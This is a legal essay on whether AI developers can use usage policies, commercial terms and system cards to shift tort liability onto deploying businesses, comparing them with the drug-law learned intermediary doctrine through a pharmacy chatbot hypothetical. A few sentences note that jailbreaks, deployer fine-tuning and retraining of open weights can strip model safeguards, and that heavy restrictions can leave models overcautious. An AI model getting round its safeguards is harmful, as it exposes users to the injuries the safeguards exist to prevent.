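# AI Usage Policies and System Cards as Warnings: The Learned Intermediary Doctrine Applied to AI Developers and Deployers

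## Developers, deploying businesses and the documents between them

AI developers train models and sell access to other businesses, which use them to build products for the public. The developer sets written rules for how the business may use the model, signs a contract with it, and publishes a report on what the model does well and badly. If a member of the public is then hurt, the developer may respond that it had warned the business. American drug makers have long relied on a similar argument, the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing physician. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on who controls what in the supply chain and on a few ideas from tort law, the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

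### From the developer to the customer

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to the people who use the finished products. The stages that matter for warnings are the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which builds it into a product or service; and the end user. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT.

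*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, describes how a model reaches the businesses that deploy it. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and then trains it further to follow instructions and avoid certain behaviour. The result is a general-purpose system. Most leading developers keep the model on servers they control and sell deployers access through an API, a connection over which the deployer's software sends text and gets text back. The deployer can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any customer's question. It can often also fine-tune the model, which means training a derivative copy on its own examples. The developer keeps control throughout and can end a deployer's access.

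Pharmacy chains are already among the deploying businesses. In March, CVS Health (2026), which has about 9,000 pharmacies in the United States, announced that its new consumer health platform, Health100, would run on Google's technology, including the Gemini models. It planned to launch the platform the same year. Google supplies tools for tuning the models and reviewing their answers. CVS also plans to let other companies build applications on the platform, which would put another business between Google and some patients. In Canada, the retailer Loblaw, which owns the Shoppers Drug Mart chain, launched a health chatbot in September. The chatbot received more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to the company (CP24, *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI*, 2026). Customers can choose to link their pharmacy records to the chatbot.

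Suppose a pharmacy chain buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to run a chatbot on its website. A customer with a sore knee asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day for a week. The chatbot replies that it is, at the dose on the packet. But the customer also takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a few days later the customer is in hospital.

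Any of the parties could have prevented this. The customer did not think to mention the warfarin. The chain had dispensed it but had not connected the chatbot to its prescription records. The developer had not trained the model to ask about other medicines before answering a question about a painkiller. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an injured person can sue the deployer, and that legal scholars have also pressed for holding developers liable. They caution that where hundreds of applications use one openly released model, it may be unfair to blame its makers for one application's failure. In California, a 2025 statute, AB 316, prevents any defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, though the developer and the chain can still blame each other.

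### What the documents are

A developer's usage policy is a binding list of prohibited uses and conditions for risky ones. The deployer accepts it to get access, and the developer can withdraw access if the deployer breaks it. In the pharmacy case, the policy might require a health professional to review any medical advice before a customer sees it. The chain would have agreed to that condition and then run the chatbot unattended.

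The commercial terms are the contract itself and deal with money moving between the two companies. They set the price, what the developer promises about the service (warranties), the most one side can owe the other (a liability cap), and whether one side must reimburse the other for outsiders' claims (an indemnity).

A system card is a report in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, test results, known failures and safeguards. The report is public, and nobody signs it. Ramakrishnan notes that in a February 2025 card, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could do so. The entries useful to the pharmacy chain would be more ordinary, such as how often the model misses a dangerous combination of drugs, if the developer tested for that.

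The customer with the sore knee has probably read none of these documents. A warning in them can help that customer only if the companies in the chain act on it.

### Written rules and built-in restrictions

A developer can also limit the model itself through built-in restrictions, which are limits enforced by the model's training or by the software and access checks around it. Ramakrishnan lists several available to a developer that keeps the model on its own servers. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, use automated and human monitoring for suspicious queries, and require proof of age or professional identity before unlocking some capabilities. Software around the model can also filter inputs and outputs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for instance, it arranged for queries on some sensitive topics to go to a less capable model. OpenAI asks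 users to verify their identity before they use its models for potentially high-risk cybersecurity work.

A written rule works only if somebody reads and obeys it. The condition about professional review did not protect the customer, because the chain ignored it. A built-in safeguard would not have depended on anyone at the chain reading the usage policy. The developer could have trained the model to ask what else the customer was taking, or a filter could have detected a question about medicines and replied with a pharmacist's phone number.

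Built-in restrictions can still fail. Ramakrishnan calls the existing ones "decidedly imperfect": users get round them with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaks), and a deployer that fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards, sometimes without the developer noticing. Restrictions can also block legitimate uses. A model that refused every question about drug doses would be little use to a hospital, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that heavy restrictions can leave models too cautious to help with sensitive subjects. A usage policy can set different rules for the hospital and the pharmacy chatbot in one sentence, whereas a model has to be trained to tell them apart. Access checks and the deployer's own system prompt can help with that.

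A developer's control also depends on how it releases the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. A person with modest technical skill can then retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how the copy is used or revoke access to it. That leaves written conditions as almost the only restriction the developer can place on its use.

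### The law an injured customer would use

Negligence, the most general tort, is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Ramakrishnan regards it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, so a customer whom the chatbot talked into buying a useless supplement would have a much weaker claim than the customer who bled.

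Product liability applies to those who sell defective products. Part of it is strict, meaning that the seller can be liable without having been careless. The standard formulations come from the Restatements, summaries of the law that courts often adopt. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open law textbook, reprints the main provisions. Under the current Restatement, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings.

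A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, however careful the maker was. The classic example is a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and the lack of that alternative makes it not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided those risks, and the lack of them makes it not reasonably safe.

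Lawyers have to keep these categories apart because the plaintiff must prove different things under each. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI excerpts, a jury awarded a truck owner $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told that a manufacturing defect is a deviation from the maker's specifications. Without that instruction, the court reasoned, the jurors might have found Ford liable for the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

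The manufacturing category will probably seldom apply to AI models. Ramakrishnan doubts that it fits even egregious flaws in a model's behaviour, and a model that gives bad advice has usually not departed from any blueprint. The pharmacy customer would more likely argue that the design was defective, because the developer could have trained the model to ask about other medicines, or that the warnings were inadequate, because the developer knew from its tests that the model missed drug interactions and did not disclose it. An injury alone would not be enough. Open Casebook notes that people also get hurt by products that work exactly as they should, and gives the example of a driver who crashes a car into a bike shop when nothing suggests the car was faulty.

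All of this assumes that a model is a product, which American law has not settled. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Services generally fall under negligence alone. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the massive scale at which AI can do harm is reason enough to treat it as a product. Ramakrishnan is more hesitant, partly because product liability would miss harms from models that a company uses internally and never sells. The dispute matters less for warnings than for some other issues, because most courts judge a failure to warn by reasonableness either way.

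The duty to warn is the obligation to tell people about risks that are not obvious. Under the Restatement, a seller who learns of a substantial risk after the sale may still have to warn people about it. Deciding whom to warn is hard when another business stands between the seller and the user. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court held that the makers of bare metal equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that somebody else added later. Sharkey reads this as support for holding AI developers responsible for some dangers that arise downstream. The precedent is limited, because the case came under maritime law and covered equipment that required the added part, where the maker had no reason to think that users would realise the danger.

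### Why the contract does not bind the customer

In the nineteenth century the developer could have defended itself simply by showing that it had no contract with the customer. Courts then generally allowed claims over defective products only from people who had dealt directly with the seller, a limit known as privity. A car buyer could sue the dealer but not the manufacturer. Sharkey recounts how *MacPherson v. Buick* rejected that rule in the early twentieth century, allowing the driver, and even a pedestrian hit by the car, to sue the manufacturer for negligence. The 1965 Restatement likewise applied strict liability to sellers even when the injured person had no contract with them.

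A clause in which the chain accepts all responsibility for medical uses does not normally take away the customer's claim against the developer, because the customer never agreed to it. (Someone who uses the developer's own consumer product has usually accepted some terms, which raises different issues.) Sharkey concludes that developers who disclaim responsibility for products built on their models "may still be liable for creating a defective component". Sharkey relies on a California Supreme Court passage about suppliers of parts in general, so this is a prediction about how courts will treat AI, not yet a holding. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has special rules for component parts and for prescription drugs, and a developer's lawyers could try to borrow from either.

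### Who is liable, who pays and who is to blame

Whether these documents shift responsibility depends on the kind of responsibility, because a document can shift legal liability, contractual cost or moral blame without shifting the other two.

Suppose the customer wins $1 million, and the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the chain and 40 per cent on the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $400,000. If the commercial terms require the chain to indemnify the developer, the chain must reimburse that sum. The customer can still collect from the developer, but the chain bears the cost. If the chain is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer bears its own share.

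The court might instead accept the comparison with drug makers and rule that the developer did its duty by warning the chain. The developer then owes nothing, unless the customer has some other claim against it. The customer has to recover everything from the chain and goes uncompensated if the chain is bankrupt. The two outcomes can look much the same to the developer while the chain is able to pay, but they are very different for the customer.

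Moral blame is separate from legal liability and from who pays. If a developer discloses in a system card that its model often misses drug interactions, the disclosure might help it in court as proof that it warned. But a newspaper reader could take the same disclosure as proof that the developer knew about the problem and sold the model to a pharmacy anyway.

Such a shift can weaken the developer's incentive to prevent injuries even when its legal liability stays the same. Suppose that training the model to ask about other medicines would cost $2 million and prevent ten injuries like this one. If the developer would otherwise pay $400,000 for each injury, the training saves it $4 million and is financially worthwhile. If a solvent chain has fully indemnified the developer, the training saves it nothing on damages, and its remaining reasons to do the work are its reputation, its regulators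 and its conscience. The chain then stands to lose $10 million and has a strong reason to want the fix. It can connect its prescription records or add its own filter, but it cannot retrain the underlying model that every other deployer also uses.

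## The learned intermediary doctrine in drug law

The learned intermediary doctrine, which an AI developer would want to borrow from drug makers, dates from the mid-twentieth century. Judges adopted it for reasons that depend on how physicians prescribe, and have refused to apply it in cases where one of those reasons was missing.

### What the rule says

Manufacturers usually have a duty to warn users. The exception for prescription drugs probably began in 1948 with *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, a New York trial court decision, according to FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*. The court saw no reason to think that physicians would set aside their own knowledge of drugs and adopt the manufacturer's view of the dose. In *Wechsler v. Hoffman-La Roche, Inc*, another New York court cited *Marcus* when it described the prescribing physician's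 supervision as coming between the manufacturer's conduct and the patient.

The doctrine's name dates from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a federal appeal over damage to a patient's retinas from the drug chloroquine. The court called the doctor a learned intermediary and reasoned that a doctor who knows about a side effect and its early symptoms has a good chance of preventing the injury. The manufacturer lost because it had not warned doctors adequately.

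In 1974, Judge Wisdom of a federal appeals court stated the general rule in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. The maker of a prescription drug has to warn only the prescribing physician of its dangers, whereas the maker of an over-the-counter medicine has to warn the buyer. Under section 6(d) of the current Restatement, published in 1998, a prescription drug's warnings are inadequate if the maker fails to give reasonable ones to the prescribers and other health professionals who are in a position to reduce the risk. The section also includes the main exception, which requires the maker to warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that those professionals will not be in that position.

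Suppose a maker warns physicians that a drug can damage the liver, and a physician prescribes it without telling the patient. In the California Supreme Court's decision in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explains that the patient then has a claim against the physician but not the maker. The maker also does not have to warn physicians about risks that are purely speculative or that the medical profession already knows.

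Almost every state accepts some version of the doctrine. In 2007 the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, counted 39 states whose courts had adopted it and eight more where federal courts had predicted that state courts would. Its scope is less settled. *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All, Part 3*, a survey by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug makers, concedes that some states lack decisions on how the doctrine applies to medical devices, biological medicines or pharmacists.

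### The premises behind it

Courts usually give several reasons for the doctrine together. These reasons are easier to test separately, because a court may find that one holds and another does not.

One reason for the doctrine is expertise, since a physician can understand a technical account of a drug's side effects that most patients can't. Groban treats this as the primary rationale.

The doctrine also assumes that the physician judges whether a particular drug suits a particular patient. Expertise alone is not enough for this, since a professor of pharmacology may understand the drug but knows nothing about the patient. Judge Wisdom described the physician's choice as "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The physician knows, or can find out, what else the patient takes and how ill the patient is, and can decide not to prescribe.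 Because the drug is available only on prescription, that decision also determines whether the patient gets it.

The physician also owes the patient a duty that does not come from the drug maker. California's informed consent rule, as Groban sets it out, requires physicians to disclose a treatment's risks and chance of success, and the risks of going without it. A physician who does not disclose them can be sued. Reed Smith (1998) also quotes the point that medical ethics and practice require a judgement "unaffected by the manufacturer's control".

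The last premise is that the maker has no practical way to reach the patient. In *West v. Searle* (1991), the Arkansas Supreme Court called direct warnings virtually impossible in many cases, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited that decision in support of the doctrine in an Arizona case. This premise has weakened the most over time, because a maker that advertises on television or runs a website for patients can hardly say it cannot reach them.

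Judges sometimes add that a direct warning could frighten patients away from a drug they need or interfere with their relationship with their doctor. Groban repeats the first concern but gives it limited weight because the patient makes the final decision about treatment.

### What the maker still owes

The doctrine changes whom the maker must warn but doesn't lower the standard for the warning. Groban rejects the idea that it gives makers immunity, because a maker that warns the physician inadequately has breached its duty to the patient, who can sue.

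In California, the patient can make that case under negligence or strict liability. A negligence claim requires proof that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known about the risk and warned of it. Under strict liability, it is enough that the manufacturer failed to warn adequately of a risk that was known or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. Both claims also require proof that the failure to warn caused the injury.

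A maker can also undo its own warning. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a California appeal court accepted that heavy promotion of a drug to doctors might cancel out the effect of a warning on the package insert. The duty to warn continues after the drug goes on sale. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (Merrill, 1968), a federal appeals court found that Wyeth had no known risk to disclose when it first sold a polio vaccine in 1962, but had to warn once reports of paralysis appeared later that year.

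Warnings are also irrelevant to a claim that the maker contaminated a batch. Claims about a drug's design follow a special rule, which matters for AI mainly as a contrast with the rule for ordinary products.

### Proving that a better warning would have mattered

When a drug maker fails to give a patient a required warning, a court has to ask what the patient would have done with it. If the maker owed the warning to the physician instead, the court has to ask what both the physician and the patient would have done.

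*Himes* concerned electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to induce a seizure. Michelle Himes received it 26 times for severe depression, after at least nine drugs had failed. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. For the purposes of its motion, Somatics accepted that the treatment had caused these injuries and that its warning was inadequate. It argued that it should still win because the doctor had testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The federal trial court agreed.

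Pharmaceutical Online (2024) reports that patients typically need the physician to testify that a different warning would have changed the treatment decision, and that most courts consider the patient's own choice irrelevant. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Himes*, holding that a patient can instead prove that the physician would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even though the physician still recommended it.

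The test is objective because patients who have already been hurt tend to say, and may sincerely believe, that they would have refused. A jury can consider how ill the patient was, what alternatives remained, how established the treatment was and how much good it was likely to do. Groban admits that it may be rare for a prudent person to refuse a last-resort treatment that the doctor thinks necessary to save the patient's life. So the decision gives patients a second but narrow route to compensation. Boranian, a lawyer who defends drug and device makers, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to extend it.

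The court in *Himes* declined to decide what happens if the physician never reads warnings at all. At the hearing, counsel for Somatics said that this doctor had read none of the material the company sent him, and argued that an unread warning cannot cause anything. That argument fits poorly with the doctrine, which lets a maker leave the patient unwarned because the law expects the physician to study the warning. The maker would then escape liability for a bad warning by proving that the physician had not studied it.

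Causation can work differently when the warning should have gone to the family, as in *Reyes*. The court applied a Texas presumption that people read adequate warnings and act on them, unless the maker produces evidence to the contrary, so the mother did not have to prove what she would have done if warned.

### Cases where a premise was missing

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. West Yellowstone had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist did not read it, and the clinic's posters did not mention a risk.

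The vaccine was legally a prescription drug, but nobody had prescribed it to Davis. Merrill held that warning the buyer was not enough without "an individualized balancing by a physician of the risks involved". Wyeth argued that the risk was less than one in a million. But the Surgeon General's committee had estimated that only about 0.9 adults per million would catch paralytic polio naturally that year. For an adult in a place with little polio, the vaccine was about as risky as going without it, so whether to take it was a genuine choice.

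Wyeth also argued that it had warned the local medical society, which had bought the vaccine and decided to go ahead. Merrill answered that Wyeth could not let its immediate purchaser choose for everyone who came to the clinic. Wyeth had to see that the warning reached them, "either by giving warning itself or by obligating the purchaser to give warning". The second option would let a maker meet its duty through its contract with the buyer. The court said little about whether an unenforced promise would be enough, and Wyeth could not easily have argued that it was, because its own salesman had managed the campaign and the company therefore knew that no warnings were getting through. Judge Hamlin dissented because Wyeth had told the medical society about the danger and put a printed warning in with the bottles.

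*Reyes* extended this to a maker that had taken no active part in the vaccinations. A nurse at a Texas county clinic gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read Wyeth's insert but, following the clinic's practice, told the mother nothing. Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would dispense the vaccine without a doctor's involvement. Wisdom replied that Wyeth had reason to know, since its own expert testified that the industry was well aware of how such clinics worked. A form in which the mother released the State of Texas from liability did not protect Wyeth, and the family kept its $200,000 verdict.

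Doctors do prescribe contraceptives, but they play a smaller part in the decision to use them. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the highest court of Massachusetts held that the maker of a birth control pill had to warn users directly. The plaintiff had a stroke after about three years on the pill, and the booklet that came with it warned of blood clots but did not use the word "stroke". The court reasoned that a healthy woman largely chooses the pill herself and may then see her doctor only once a year. The maker could also reach her easily, because federal rules already required it to supply written information for patients. The usual rule therefore had weak support from either the physician's individual judgement or the difficulty of reaching the patient.

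Consumer advertising undermines the practical premise most directly. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the doctrine bar women's claims over Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had marketed to them. Berman & Simmons' *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Liability Law*, a law firm's guide, quotes the court's distinction between failing to inform patients and misinforming them by promoting a product while withholding its side effects. The court kept the doctrine for manufacturers that deal only with physicians. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* points out that the exception was surprising because New Jersey had already written the doctrine into statute, and that no other state followed it for eight years.

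West Virginia then went further in a case about Propulsid, a stomach drug. Nancy Gellner died suddenly on the third day after she began taking it. Her doctor had prescribed it and given her samples from the maker's sales representatives, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Karl*. Her estate sued the doctor and the maker, Janssen, which argued that its warnings to the doctor were enough. In *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis refused to adopt the doctrine, citing changes in the drug industry and in relations between physicians and patients. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2007) instead held drug makers to the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer.

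Maynard (2007), in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation*, concurred and worried that if a small-town physician prescribed a heavily advertised drug and the patient was hurt, the doctrine would release the company and leave the physician as the only defendant. Starcher (2007), in the same case, called the doctrine bad public policy. A dissent at the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals replied that the Restatement's exceptions already dealt with the hard cases. The dissent has the stronger argument on the facts of *Karl*, because a doctor had chosen the drug for a particular patient and, as the Federalist Society notes, advertising was not at issue.

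Goodwin (2014), a federal judge in West Virginia, recorded Boston Scientific's argument that *Karl* covered drugs but not medical devices. In 2016 the state legislature replaced *Karl* with a statute that adopted the learned intermediary doctrine for both.

### The rule for other businesses that buy and resell

Chemical companies, asbestos suppliers and makers of sports equipment also sell to businesses that stand between them and the public. They are covered by the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a rule less favorable to suppliers, which sometimes lets them rely on a knowledgeable business buyer to pass warnings on. The doctrine comes from comment n to section 388 of the 1965 Restatement. The comment requires reasonable care to ensure that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it, and calls for weighing the size of the risk against the burden of warning them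 directly.

Courts in some states also call the sophisticated intermediary doctrine the "learned intermediary doctrine", which causes confusion. The California Supreme Court adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine under that name in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which used scraps containing it in cement pipe. William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979, and it carried no warning. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The jury put 49 per cent of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18 per cent on Special Electric and the rest on others.

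Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn the country's largest and oldest maker of asbestos products about asbestos. The court held that a supplier using the defence must prove two things. First, it adequately warned the buyer, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Second, it actually and reasonably relied on that buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

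Whether the supplier reasonably relied on the buyer depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. The buyer's reputation, its own legal duty to warn, and its incentives all matter. A manufacturer, for example, may prefer not to disclose an ingredient that would put customers off. A supplier can't ignore facts it knows that indicate a substantial risk that the warning won't reach users.

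Special Electric failed both parts. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but nothing showed that it knew how much more hazardous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not even warned its own workers until the mid-1970s.

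The defence succeeded in *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), which the California Supreme Court discusses with approval. A maker of ski bindings had told a rental shop that its bindings did not work with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to spot and treat those boots. The maker had no practical way to warn each skier, and the shop had its own duty to do so. The maker was not liable when a binding failed to release.

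The main difference from the drug rule is the effect of an adequate warning to the intermediary. A drug maker that has adequately warned the physician has normally done its duty, whether or not the physician tells the patient. A supplier of asbestos or ski bindings that has adequately warned its intermediary has met only half of the test, and usually has to persuade a jury about the rest. The burden of proof differs too. Groban insists that the learned intermediary doctrine defines the drug maker's duty and is not a defence, so the patient has to prove that the warning to the physician was inadequate. In *Webb*, the supplier had to prove the defence.

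Two of the seven justices thought even this too lenient. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric was liable, but objected to any rule that lets a supplier give no warning because the buyer should already know of the danger. She wrote that warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing and can be done in the sales contract or on the packaging. She also doubted that suppliers still cannot reach end users, given modern information technology. Which of the two rules an AI developer could hope to use would depend on whether the business deploying its model is more like a physician or more like Johns-Manville.

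### Whether physicians act on warnings

The drug rule assumes that physicians will act on the warnings they receive. Propulsid (cisapride), the drug in *Karl*, provides an unusually good test of that assumption. It could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strengthened the label's boxed warning to rule out use in these patients, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals about the change.

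Smalley and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, compared prescribing in the year before the label change with the year after. They used the computerised records of two managed care organisations and one state Medicaid programme, which covered 24,840 cisapride users before the change and 22,459 after it. They measured the share of users in each period whose records showed an illness or another medicine that the new label listed as a reason not to take cisapride. That share fell from 26 to 24 per cent at the first organisation, from 30 to 28 per cent at the second, and from 60 to 58 per cent in the Medicaid programme. It was only slightly lower among patients who started the drug after the warning, so the result can't be explained by doctors leaving existing patients on a drug that seemed to suit them.

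The study had no comparison group, and records can't show whether a doctor had considered the danger and accepted it. The number of users also fell by about a tenth, so some doctors may have responded by no longer prescribing the drug at all, which a percentage of the remaining users would not reflect. Even so, more than half of the Medicaid patients taking cisapride still should not have been, according to its label. In 2000 the maker withdrew the drug from general sale in the United States and kept it available only through a restricted programme.

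Some drug warnings had different effects from cisapride's. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug classes, about a third of them on antidepressants. Some warnings had quick and large effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about a particular drug often cut its use sharply. Advice to monitor patients more closely increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to others as well.

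Physicians do respond to warnings, but often bluntly. They seem more willing to stop using a drug than to work out which patients can take it safely, although the doctrine relies on them to make that individual judgement. A court applying the doctrine does not normally ask how physicians in general behave, so a manufacturer could see its warning change almost nothing and still have done its duty. But a supplier judged under *Webb* that knew buyers were ignoring its warnings on that scale would struggle to show that relying on those buyers was reasonable.

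## What usage policies, commercial terms and system cards tell a deploying business

A drug maker can rely on the learned intermediary doctrine only if it gave the physician an adequate warning. An AI developer making the same argument would need a comparable warning in its usage policy, commercial terms or system card, but much of the content of those documents is not a warning.

Some clauses inform the deployer of a danger, such as the model stating falsehoods. Others give instructions for safe use, such as requiring a pharmacist to check an answer. The rest prohibit a use or allocate costs between the developer and the deployer. A drug label mostly informs and instructs. It doesn't stop an American doctor from prescribing the drug for an unlisted purpose or make the doctor pay the manufacturer's damages.

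### Informing the deployer of a danger

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a fairly direct warning. The deployer acknowledges that factual statements in the model's answers may be "false, incomplete, misleading or not reflective of recent events or information", and it must tell its own users not to rely on such statements without checking them. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, sells access to the Grok models. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require business customers to accept that outputs may be inaccurate or biased, and that they alone must evaluate an answer before relying on it or passing it on.

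Anthropic's notice requirement resembles an option the court allowed in *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, where the maker could have met its duty by requiring the buyer to warn the public. But Anthropic's warning covers every mistake a model could make in any field, so a pharmacy customer who read it would learn nothing about taking painkillers with blood thinners. In *Webb*, the buyer knew about asbestos in general but not about the greater hazard of crocidolite, and the supplier lost. A developer would be in a similar position if its tests showed that the model often missed drug interactions and it told deployers only that answers may be incomplete.

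SpaceXSI also requires the deployer to bind end users to enforceable terms that are "no less protective of SpaceXSI and the Services" than its own. That clause extends SpaceXSI's restrictions to end users but does not require the deployer to pass on a warning.

### Instructing the deployer in safe use

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives the most detailed instructions. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Before a deployer gives an individual advice in a high-risk field such as medicine, law or personal finance, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the advice and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the advice, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The deployer must also tell the recipient that it used AI to produce the advice. It doesn't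 have to name Anthropic or the model, so an injured recipient may not know which developer to sue.

It is hard to tell whether this rule would have covered the customer with the sore knee. Anthropic counts any recommendation to start a medicine or adjust its dose as medical advice. But the rule excludes general information about how a treatment works, as long as the deployer does not apply it to the individual's circumstances. The chatbot had said that a week of daily ibuprofen was safe at the dose on the packet. The customer's lawyer would call that a recommendation about a medicine and its dose. The chain would reply that the chatbot had only repeated what anyone could read on the packet.

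The exclusion also gives deployers a reason not to have a chatbot ask users what other medicines they take. A chatbot that asked and tailored its answer would clearly be applying information to an individual, so a pharmacist would have to review the answer first. A chatbot that asks nothing is more dangerous but more likely to qualify for the exclusion. A careful deployer could avoid this problem by having the chatbot ask about blood thinners and refer anyone who takes them to a pharmacist, but Anthropic does not require that design.

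OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are looser. OpenAI forbids businesses from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but it does not define appropriate involvement. A pharmacist who read every answer before it went out would presumably be enough, but one who approved the chatbot's instructions months earlier, or who checks a sample of conversations each month, might not be. The October 2025 version, which Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes, prohibited the "provision" of such advice, so the new wording on building and offering tools is aimed more clearly at deployers. OpenAI separately requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in medicine and other sensitive areas.

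A short passage in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) comes closest to a drug label. It covers ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version that OpenAI sells to health organisations. Users must verify the information and exercise independent professional judgement about a patient, without relying primarily or solely on the output. They must not use the product to analyse medical images, genomic sequences or heart tracings. These instructions are specific and go to an organisation whose staff could follow them, whereas a retail chatbot answers the customer with no clinician in the conversation.

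Google leaves more of the work to the deployer. In a 2025 version of its terms for the Gemini API, Google made deployers responsible for determining the "necessary and appropriate safety settings and factuality tools" for their use, without explaining how to do so. Its terms for a narrower product can be more specific. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* require customers of Co-Scientist, a research tool that suggests experimental approaches, to review, validate and adapt its suggestions before using them.

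### Prohibiting a use

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibit deployers from using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. The 2026 version still has a medical ban, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. CVS may run its health platform on Gemini without necessarily breaking Google's rules, because the 2024 terms did not govern a customer's direct use of Google Cloud, and a company of that size may well have negotiated its own contract. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies across many of its products, is milder. It bars automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in healthcare and other high-risk fields if no human supervises them.

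A ban of this kind is a little like a contraindication, the part of a drug label that lists the patients who should not take the drug, except that a contraindication identifies a particular danger. A pharmacy chain reading Google's ban would learn that it should not proceed, but not whether the model recommends wrong doses, misses interactions, or performs quite well and Google's lawyers are being cautious. If the chain proceeded anyway, the ban would probably help Google in court more than it had helped anyone design the chatbot.

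OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness, but the same document contains the instructions for ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI might reconcile the two by saying that the clinician makes the diagnosis and the software only helps. The statement may also have a regulatory purpose, since the FDA considers a product's intended use when deciding whether software is a medical device. Either way, a hospital that has bought the healthcare product cannot learn from this statement what could go wrong.

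Many prohibitions are unrelated to danger to end users. For example, OpenAI forbids customers from training substitutes for its models on those models' outputs, and Anthropic forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards its models.

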